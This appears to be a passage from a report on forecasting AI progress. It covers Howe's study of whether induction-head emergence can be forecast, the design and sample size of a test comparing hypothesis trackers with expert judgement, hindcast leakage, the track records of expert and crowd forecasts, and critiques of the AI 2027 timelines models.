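In a much closer precedent, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a small language model would acquire a particular ability during training. The paper is unusual in defining alarms, leads and false alarms before measuring them. According to Howe, earlier work on warning signs in training had not reported lead times at a controlled false-alarm rate. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

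The ability was induction, in which a model that has seen one item follow another earlier in a text predicts that the same will happen again. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in the random numbers that started each run. Each model acquired induction suddenly, at some point between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. Before that, each developed a component that induction builds on, which attends to the previous item in the text. Howe's alarm went off when this component's strength crossed a fixed threshold.

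He compared the alarm with a simpler one based on the model's loss, a measure of its average prediction error. He gave the loss alarm the best threshold he could find with hindsight. Both alarms ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The component alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. The loss alarm had a median lead of 50 steps, and in at least one run it came after the event.

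Rank correlation can't detect this difference, because it depends only on the order of the alarms. An alarm that sounded at the exact moment of every event would have a perfect rank correlation and a lead time of zero. Howe registered rank correlation as his only measure of success, and he reports this as a design mistake. A test of AI forecasts could have the same flaw if it only checked whether milestones arrived in the predicted order.

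To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where induction is no use, and five had only one layer, which is too few. The component alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. He then designed a second artificial language in which attending to the previous item was useful on its own. In ten runs where the models still could not learn induction, the component developed anyway and set off a false alarm every time.

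A rule that also required the first behavioural signs of induction gave no false alarms in those ten runs. In runs on the same language where the models could learn induction, it had a median lead of 1,900 steps. Moving a threshold trades lead time against false alarms, but better evidence can improve both. The result shows that a false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of failure the evaluator has tested. For AI milestones, the hardest test would be a case where every indicator looks promising and the milestone still doesn't arrive.

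Howe reports no false alarms for the combined rule in 33 runs without induction. Even if those runs were independent and typical, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%. The lead time also needs to be compared with a baseline. Someone who had watched a few earlier runs could have predicted at the start, several thousand steps before any alarm, that induction would appear after roughly 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The component alarm was useful because it narrowed that 1,750-step range to about 300 steps.

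The alarm's timing also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model. Halving it made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Howe found that the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the event in all 80 usable runs, and this rule correctly predicted the range for five fresh runs at a new learning rate. Likewise, a forecaster who has measured a typical lead of six months for some AI indicator should not expect the lead to stay at six months if progress doubles in speed.

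The study covers one ability in small models, mostly trained on artificial languages, and it didn't compare an explicit forecast with human judgement. Howe points out that the leading AI companies train each large model only once, cannot compare it with versions in which an ability was blocked, and do not know the precursors of most abilities that worry people. His work is a guide to how to run a test, but it gives no reason to expect explicit tracking to forecast better than expert judgement.

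### A test on AI milestones

The fairest test would randomly assign AI experts to either keep hypothesis trackers or forecast informally. The two groups would otherwise have the same training, team sizes, working hours and pay. Each month, both would receive the same packet of papers, benchmark results and company announcements, and submit their forecasts on the same day. If some participants have confidential information, the organisers should exclude them or share the information with everyone.

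These conditions follow rules that the psychologist Paul Meehl set out in 1954 for contests between human judgement and statistical formulas. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), both methods must have access to the same data, and the formula must be tested on cases that were not used to build it. In studies that followed these rules, formulas almost always tied with or beat people. But those studies covered subjects such as medical diagnosis and parole, where there are many similar cases to learn from. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues note that geopolitical history unfolds only once, which makes models hard to build, and the same is true of AI progress.

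A third forecast should come from a trend-only control, a formula that extends each benchmark's past trend without using rival hypotheses. The size of the formula's past errors is used to turn the result into a probability. Karger and colleagues recommend such comparisons because people have repeatedly struggled to beat simple extrapolation. Without the control, the organisers couldn't tell whether a tracker was early because its keepers weighed evidence well or because keeping it led them to look at the trend.

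An independent panel should write the milestones, since the tracker's keepers might choose ones that suit their indicators. The panel should include some milestones that AI systems will probably not reach by the deadline, and some that resemble Howe's second language. For example, one milestone could be a model exceeding a certain score on a software benchmark, and another could be AI agents completing half of a company's day-long research tasks without help. Rising benchmark scores would be evidence for both, but AI systems might reach the first without reaching the second.

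The organisers then register the milestones, deadlines, thresholds and main calculation before the first forecast, so that they can't choose the most flattering version of a method afterwards. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of studies, describes the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% as a common misconception. The figure came from the Good Judgment Project's best-performing method of combining forecasts. If researchers try several methods and report whichever did best, some of its lead is luck. The same would happen if someone ran ten trackers with different priors and compared the earliest one with the experts' median.

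The registered rule will count some alarms as false because the milestone arrives just after its deadline, although a decision-maker might have been glad of the warning. Howe similarly distinguishes runs in which an ability can never appear from runs that stopped too soon. The organisers can keep watching each milestone for another six months and report late arrivals separately, without changing the main result.

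If trackers help mainly by making people revisit their forecasts, asking the informal group for a number every month would give it the same benefit and hide the effect. To test this, the organisers could add a fourth group of experts who update only when they want to. If the tracker group beat this group but not the one with monthly deadlines, a monthly reminder would work as well as a tracker and take much less work.

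### How many milestones the test needs

The organisers should use a paired comparison here too, averaging the differences in lead across milestones. In the invented table, the median leads at the 60% threshold differ by four months, but the median of the eight differences is 2.5 months.

How many milestones they need depends on the size of the true gap and how much the gap varies. Suppose the tracker is really three months earlier on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of six months. With n independent milestones, the standard error of the average is 6/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. This gives

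n = (2.8 × 6 / 3)² ≈ 32

These have to be milestones that AI systems reach, since the others have no lead time. If AI systems reach two-thirds of the registered milestones before their deadlines, the organisers need to register 48. Testing the median difference instead of the average would require about 57% more milestones if the differences follow a normal curve.

The harder problem is that AI milestones aren't independent. A single new training technique can bring forward results in software, mathematics and science at once, and a tracker that gave it the right weight would be early on all of them. If every pair of differences has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of milestones is therefore

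n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 32 milestones and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective sample size is 32/10.3, or about 3. The standard error rises from about 1.1 months to 3.4, which is more than the gap the test is meant to detect. The chance of detecting that gap falls from 80% to about 14%.

Adding more milestones of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. An effective number of 32 would require a correlation below about 0.03, and even at 0.02 the test would need 87 reached milestones.

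Howe found an extreme case in five publicly available sets of Pythia models. All five acquired induction after about the same amount of training text, because they shared the settings that determine the timing. The five sets were therefore no better than one for testing whether an alarm could predict differences in timing.

The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two groups' lead times, not between the milestones' arrival dates. A surprise release that makes both groups raise their forecasts in the same month does not change the difference between them, so the correlation could be well below 0.3 even when milestones arrive in bunches. The organisers need a pilot study to estimate it, and should run one before they choose a sample size.

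They can also spread the milestones over different fields and periods. If the milestones fall into groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the test needs about 61 reached milestones. Sixteen groups of four would be enough, which would require registering about 96 milestones if two-thirds arrive in time. Four fields observed over four half-years would make sixteen groups, but only if no advance affected all four fields or lasted from one half-year to the next. In practice the test would probably need to run longer than two years.

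A good average result from a small sample can be very weak evidence. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* compared methods of predicting whether repeat experiments would confirm earlier results. Given one economics replication that succeeded and one that failed, the best methods would assign the successful one a higher probability of success about 75% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and the confidence intervals included that figure.

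### Hindcasts and leakage

A hindcast runs a forecasting method on a past period, using only what people knew then, so there is no need to wait for outcomes. Someone could feed a tracker the evidence available in each month from January 2025, note when it raised alarms, and compare the alarms with the forecasts that experts published at the time. The main danger is leakage, in which later knowledge gets into the forecasts.

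People who rerun a tracker for 2025 already know what happened, so they will find it hard to judge the evidence as it looked then. An AI system has an advantage if its training data ended before that period. The AI systems in Murphy's hindcasts had stated training cut-offs earlier than the question dates. Murphy limited web searches to pages from before each forecast date and used a language model to remove results that still revealed later events. He also cut off data series at the forecast date and blocked websites that would reveal the answers.

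Even so, an audit by another model found later information in about 1.5% of the search results that got through. If each result had an independent 1.5% chance of containing a leak, a forecast based on 50 results would have a 53% chance of including at least one. Many leaks would be irrelevant to the question, but a single article written after a breakthrough could ruin a measurement of lead time by triggering an alarm months too early.

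Filters can't remove hindsight from the design of the tracker. For example, the earlier worked example included a 122-day doubling time that matched later measurements suspiciously well. Whoever chooses the milestones also knows which advances turned out to be important, and will tend to leave out expected advances that never happened. Revised data also leak later information, so a hindcast has to use the time horizons METR had published by each date, even if it later corrected them.

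Leakage also favours the tracker over the experts, because the tracker's designer knew the outcome and the experts did not when they made their published forecasts. A hindcast is therefore weak evidence for the claim if the tracker is several months earlier than the experts, but stronger evidence against it if the tracker fails to beat them despite this advantage.

Good results on old data can be misleading. In Howe's experiments on a different kind of sudden learning, one signal had a lead of 34,200 steps on the runs he had used to validate it. When he applied the rule unchanged to new runs, it gave false alarms where the model never learned the task. It had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training. Hindcasts are still useful for setting thresholds and for estimating the spread and correlation of the lead differences, as long as the final comparison uses milestones whose outcomes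 nobody knows yet.

### Results that would confirm or refute the claim

With an effective sample of 32 milestones and a standard deviation of six months, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 months on either side of the average. The organisers could then register the following interpretations, assuming similar false-alarm rates:

| Tracker's average lead over the monthly informal group | 95% interval, in months | Interpretation |
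|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9 to 5.1 | Supports the claim, if the tracker also leads the trend-only control |
| 1.5 months | −0.6 to 3.6 | Undecided |
| None | −2.1 to 2.1 | Refutes a lead of three months, but not a smaller one |
| −3 months | −5.1 to −0.9 | The experts were earlier |

If the trend-only control leads the experts by as much as the tracker does, the test supports extrapolation and gives no reason to keep a tracker. If the tracker leads the experts only when its false-alarm rate is high, it may suit people who can take precautions easily, but the general claim fails. The claim also fails if the tracker loses its lead once the evaluator sets the thresholds to match the experts' false-alarm rate, as in the invented example.

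The methods' false-alarm rates may differ in the test even if they were matched on earlier milestones, so the organisers should also register how large an excess of false alarms they will accept. In a test with 96 milestones, about 32 would not be reached. If both methods had a true false-alarm rate of 10% and their false alarms were independent, the observed rates could still differ by up to 15 percentage points by chance. A test large enough to detect a three-month lead could therefore rule out only a large excess of false alarms.

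## How expert judgement has fared on AI progress

Nobody has yet run a test like the one in the previous section, but researchers have collected forecasts of AI progress since 2016, and many of the target dates have passed. The results show how far off the forecasts were, and often in which direction. They show much less about when forecasters changed their minds, because most projects asked each person only once.

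### The same survey six years apart

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. For each task, the researchers estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing it. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found no bias, with median dates too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one prediction that the researchers had been 90% sure of turned out wrong, that AI would by then have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

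Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. This time nine tasks came earlier than the median forecast date and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of success that early below 10%.

AI systems had already done some of the tasks when the researchers answered the survey. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that task was 2027. Questions about tasks AI had already done may have confused people, so the five tasks that ChatGPT managed about three months after the survey are a fairer check. The median forecasts had put those tasks between four and ten years away.

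These answers would have given poor early warning. A reader who raised an alarm for every task whose median date was within two years would have raised only one, for Angry Birds, which AI had still not mastered when Alexander wrote. She would have missed the five tasks that were three months away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked. They put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. If someone always answers "six years", the milestone never gets closer in her forecast, so the forecast can never cross a threshold. In 2016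 this habit happened to produce accurate dates, so a good score in one period may be weak evidence of accuracy in the next.

### A platform with no overall bias

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Across these, Metaculus's combined forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low.

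The errors balanced because Metaculus forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The benchmarks are the closest of these to the milestones in this report's claim, and some of the overestimated quantities have little to do with AI capability. The questions about computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

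Metaculus forecasts on these AI questions were also not very accurate. The site uses a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The average score was 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all of the site's numerical questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less work into them.

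Open Philanthropy's analysis used the last forecast before each question closed, so a crowd that predicted a result a year ahead would get the same score as one that predicted it only on the final day. The analysis is therefore good evidence about whether forecasts were biased, but it provides almost no evidence about how early forecasters anticipated results.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

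In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts over four months in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned results that AI systems went on to achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to them:

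| Result that occurred | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

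All four results surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, and each surprised the superforecasters more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. This calculation assumes the results are independent, but rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they count as a single piece of evidence, a typical single ratio of about 2.8 is a better summary.

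The experts' advantage may have come from a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, rather than from knowing more about AI. In the same tournament, experts on climate technology also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

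Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which helped the formulas somewhat, so this result may not hold for AI benchmarks alone.

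*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result therefore dates from almost three years before the event. The tournament has no record of whether or when they later changed their minds.

### Enthusiasts forecasting one year ahead

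Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, an online publication, invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. It recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes the participants as fairly junior. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

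| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
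| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This group forecast the benchmarks much better than the 2022 panels did. Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, and the organisers gave everyone a starting value to extrapolate from. But the organisers updated some of those values only several weeks after the survey opened, and a few people still reasoned from the lower SWE-bench figure.

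Participants' written reasons explain some of the misses. On Cybench, several people expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Others said only that the test looked hard, and they didn't extend the trend. The revenue question's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion, but using that figure would not have made the forecast accurate. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

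The group did worse when it had no trend to extend. OpenAI rated its models' risks in several areas, and survey respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show much about skill, but these ratings are closer than benchmark scores to the risks a government would want to be warned about.

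Among the enthusiasts, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so expecting fast progress does not seem to explain why the enthusiasts did well. Those who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, which made them more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

The public platform Metaculus also asked about FrontierMath, in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The latest estimate from its 22 forecasters was 42.4%. They could revise their forecasts as results came in, so the estimate's accuracy isn't comparable with that of a forecast made a year ahead.

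### A monthly panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It comes closest to a continuous record of informal judgement, though most of the monthly surveys contain new questions instead of repeating old ones.

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than six months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest's participants had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The two questions may have used different starting scores, but the AI Digest forecast was clearly better here, even though it was made earlier and by a less selective group.

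The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, says the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

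A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which those models had not solved. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the experts' 14% is about two problems. The experts badly underestimated the score, but the jump in what AI systems could do was smaller than the percentages suggest.

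In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
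| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This meant that nearly all the progress the experts and superforecasters had expected for the whole year had already happened.

The two columns imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which is close to METR's older trend for the 50% horizon. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but the experts' median forecast for this was three to four years, or at least two years per doubling. Many experts seem to have extended the old trend to the end of the year and then expected a sharp slowdown. However, the figures are medians from separate questions, so any given expert may not have held exactly this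 view.

A median also hides disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. A minority can be right early without moving the median much, so reporting only the median may leave out a warning.

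### The choice of questions

Each of these verdicts depends on which questions the organisers chose. They tend to pick hard benchmarks on which scores have already begun to rise, since a question about a test where scores stay at zero is uninteresting. When AI improves quickly, results on such benchmarks are likely to exceed the forecasts. With more questions about supercomputers or public opinion, the same forecasters can appear to forecast too high. For example, the AI Digest's participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%.

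A survey's answer options can also limit what respondents can express. A forum post, *A major flaw* (2025), criticised a LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 because even the slow scenario described systems close to human-level AI. A panellist who expected much less progress had no matching scenario, so her answer would have overstated the progress she expected.

Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though nobody has formally validated it. If the proof holds, the median forecast was almost three decades too late.

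LEAP's experts seem to have done much better on a similar question. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. If the proof holds, they were right to consider this more likely than not. But spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is only 4% a year, so the forecast would have given a government in 2025 little reason to prepare for 2026.

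### When forecasters changed their minds

LEAP has so far repeated one question, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'.

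These averages don't show which group moved first. The two readings were about nine months apart, so if both groups changed their minds in between, either could have led by almost nine months. The test in the previous section was meant to detect a lead of three months. The scale also measures social impact, and someone can learn that AI is improving faster without expecting it to matter more by 2040.

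Public statements give more dates, but the dates are no better. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* collects forecasts from people who have made more than one. Its author rounded the dates when forecasts were made to four points to keep the chart readable, and the first point covers 2023 and everything before it. The author also had to guess at comparable confidence intervals because the forecasters had used different kinds.

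Written reasons would help if forecasters said in them what evidence would change the forecast, but they often give an analogy instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulators have to approve a technology one city at a time. This is a sensible reason to expect slow adoption, but nobody could tell from the analogy how many approvals in the next six months would show that he was wrong, or when he should have updated.

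### Todd's review

Todd's October 2026 review concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. By his account, things they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. He also rates the scenario *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later nearer 75%.

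The low ranking for superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament better than LEAP's recent surveys. In those surveys, experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers, and when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. But when asked about time horizons in spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. They may have learned from their earlier misses, or the question may have suited people who extrapolate from trends.

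We need to know the company leaders' false-alarm rate to judge whether they deserve Todd's praise. His rule of thumb works for predictions that came true a little late, but it doesn't cover predictions that have not come true. Without a count of those, we can't tell whether the leaders gave good warnings or just expected everything to happen soon.

He reports that, of the five formal forecasts he had made for LEAP and could now assess, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He had also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

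His change of mind is the closest thing in this record to a dated warning. He writes that by the end of 2025 he had stopped placing his forecasts halfway between the slower and faster trends. The illustrative tracker did not move decisively until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, so by his account informal judgement shifted at least seven weeks earlier.

However, Todd wrote that account ten months afterwards, when he knew which trend had held. His 23% forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, presumably from the survey of November and December 2025, was still far too low. He also forecast that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026. If he gave that forecast in the spring survey, it implies a doubling about every four months from the 1.5-hour starting point, which is the faster trend. These two forecasts place his change of mind between late November 2025 and early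 May 2026, and the tracker moved within that period. A monthly log of one probability, such as the chance that the faster trend would last through 2026, would have shown whether he or the tracker moved first.

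## How explicit models of AI progress have fared

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has published its forecasting models, their code and most of its reasons for changing them. Outsiders can therefore often tell when a forecast moved and whether new evidence caused the change, unlike with the survey panels. None of the main milestones it forecasts has arrived, so nobody can score its dates yet. For now, outsiders can check only the models' logic and what the models implied for 2025 and 2026.

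### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how AI might automate AI research and overtake humans. The scenario came with a simulation to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff.

One version of the simulation started from METR's 80% time horizon and extrapolated it to a threshold that each forecaster chose by judgement. It then shortened the estimated time to reach that threshold to account for AI speeding up AI research. The simulation drew most inputs from probability distributions and repeated the calculation many times. It did not use Bayes' rule, so when METR published a new measurement, the forecasters had to change an input by hand and run the simulation again.

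The forecasters gave about 40% weight to steady exponential growth and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months, so n doublings took

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This can never exceed 45 months, however large n is, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting value. A computational physicist who reviewed the equations and code in 2025 made this a central objection. A Reddit user had already cut the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The most likely arrival was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

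The choice of threshold made little difference on this curve too. One forecaster required a time horizon of 1.5 months of work and the other required 10 years, which is 80 times as long. Starting from 15 minutes, those thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings away, which the formula converts to 29 and 37 months, a difference of about eight months.

The physicist also objected that the simulation treated the 15 minutes and the 10% as exactly known, although METR's measurements have wide error bars. One of the forecasters' arguments for the superexponential curve supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, but if older models were ready long before their release dates, progress from the old models to the new ones took longer than those dates suggest.

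Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo withdrew that argument, agreed that a graph they had circulated misrepresented a typical run, and paid the critic $500. They did not accept that the conclusion was unsound. They thought growth could well be superexponential at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also defended using intuition where data are missing, and thought their model was still the least bad one available. An updated version of the model already allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

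### Revising a model and updating on evidence

In December 2025 the group replaced this simulation with a new one. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model's dates for full coding automation were about three to five years later than the old one's. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated. That is mostly a change in how the model represents research, and it did not require any surprising behavior from AI systems.

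Bayes' rule does not cover a change like this, because a rebuilt model changes what the hypotheses predict. The two effects can be separated if the modellers keep the old version and run it on the new data. If f(d) is the date that a version f produces from data d, then

f_new(d_new) − f_old(d_old) = [f_old(d_new) − f_old(d_old)] + [f_new(d_new) − f_old(d_new)]

The first bracket is the effect of the evidence and the second is the effect of the rebuild. In an invented example, the old version forecast January 2029 in the spring and July 2029 on December's data, while the new version forecast January 2033 on the same data. The evidence then explains six months of the four-year change, and the rebuild explains the other three and a half years.

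If a forecast crosses an alarm threshold because someone fixed an equation, the date of the alarm depends on when they found the mistake. Any early-warning lead time calculated from that date therefore measures how quickly the modellers checked their work. The same problem arises when rebuilding the model cancels an alarm. Anyone testing such a model has to follow one fixed version or treat each version as a separate forecaster.

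Lifland's own forecasts show how the two kinds of change mix in practice. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Main reasons he gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
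| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early runs of the AI 2027 model, and high scores on a research benchmark |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished AI 2027 model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI could slow programmers down |
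| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the replacement model |

The largest change in his forecast came from watching AI systems improve. His median moved three times in 2025, and each time a model was among the reasons. He wrote down some of his reasons long afterwards, and he says he has partly forgotten those for two of the 2024 entries.

Kokotajlo's forecasts give less support to explicit models. From December 2022 to January 2025 his median for AGI was 2027. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that went into the AI 2027 model. By January 2026 it was December 2030, partly because progress had been slower than the AI 2027 scenario described. In November 2026 he and his colleagues gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. His judgement from before the model was therefore closer to his present view than the later dates he held while building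 models, though his present view may also be wrong.

News reports exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, the group's most likely year when it published the scenario, with later medians. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In April 2025, the two men's medians were already 2028 and 2031.

The December revision made the group's model less optimistic about AI speeding up research. If METR's November 2026 report is right to date the doubling of Anthropic's pace from October 2025, that speed-up was just beginning, and a government relying on the model would have relaxed at the wrong time.

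### Grading the scenario

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Their earlier estimate was about 65%. They had dropped some older predictions from the new comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

The measures behind the average differ widely. A critic of the first grading noted that, by the group's own estimate, AI was speeding up research only 17% as much as the scenario had projected for that point. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. By November, METR's estimate implied that the same kind of speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Work inside OpenAI suggests the reverse. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that its agents complete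 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

Kokotajlo uses the grade to update his forecast. He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then speeds up or slows down the rest to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI that could replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method is more disciplined than starting again from intuition each time, but it adjusts only the speed, so it works badly if progress stalls or takes a different course.

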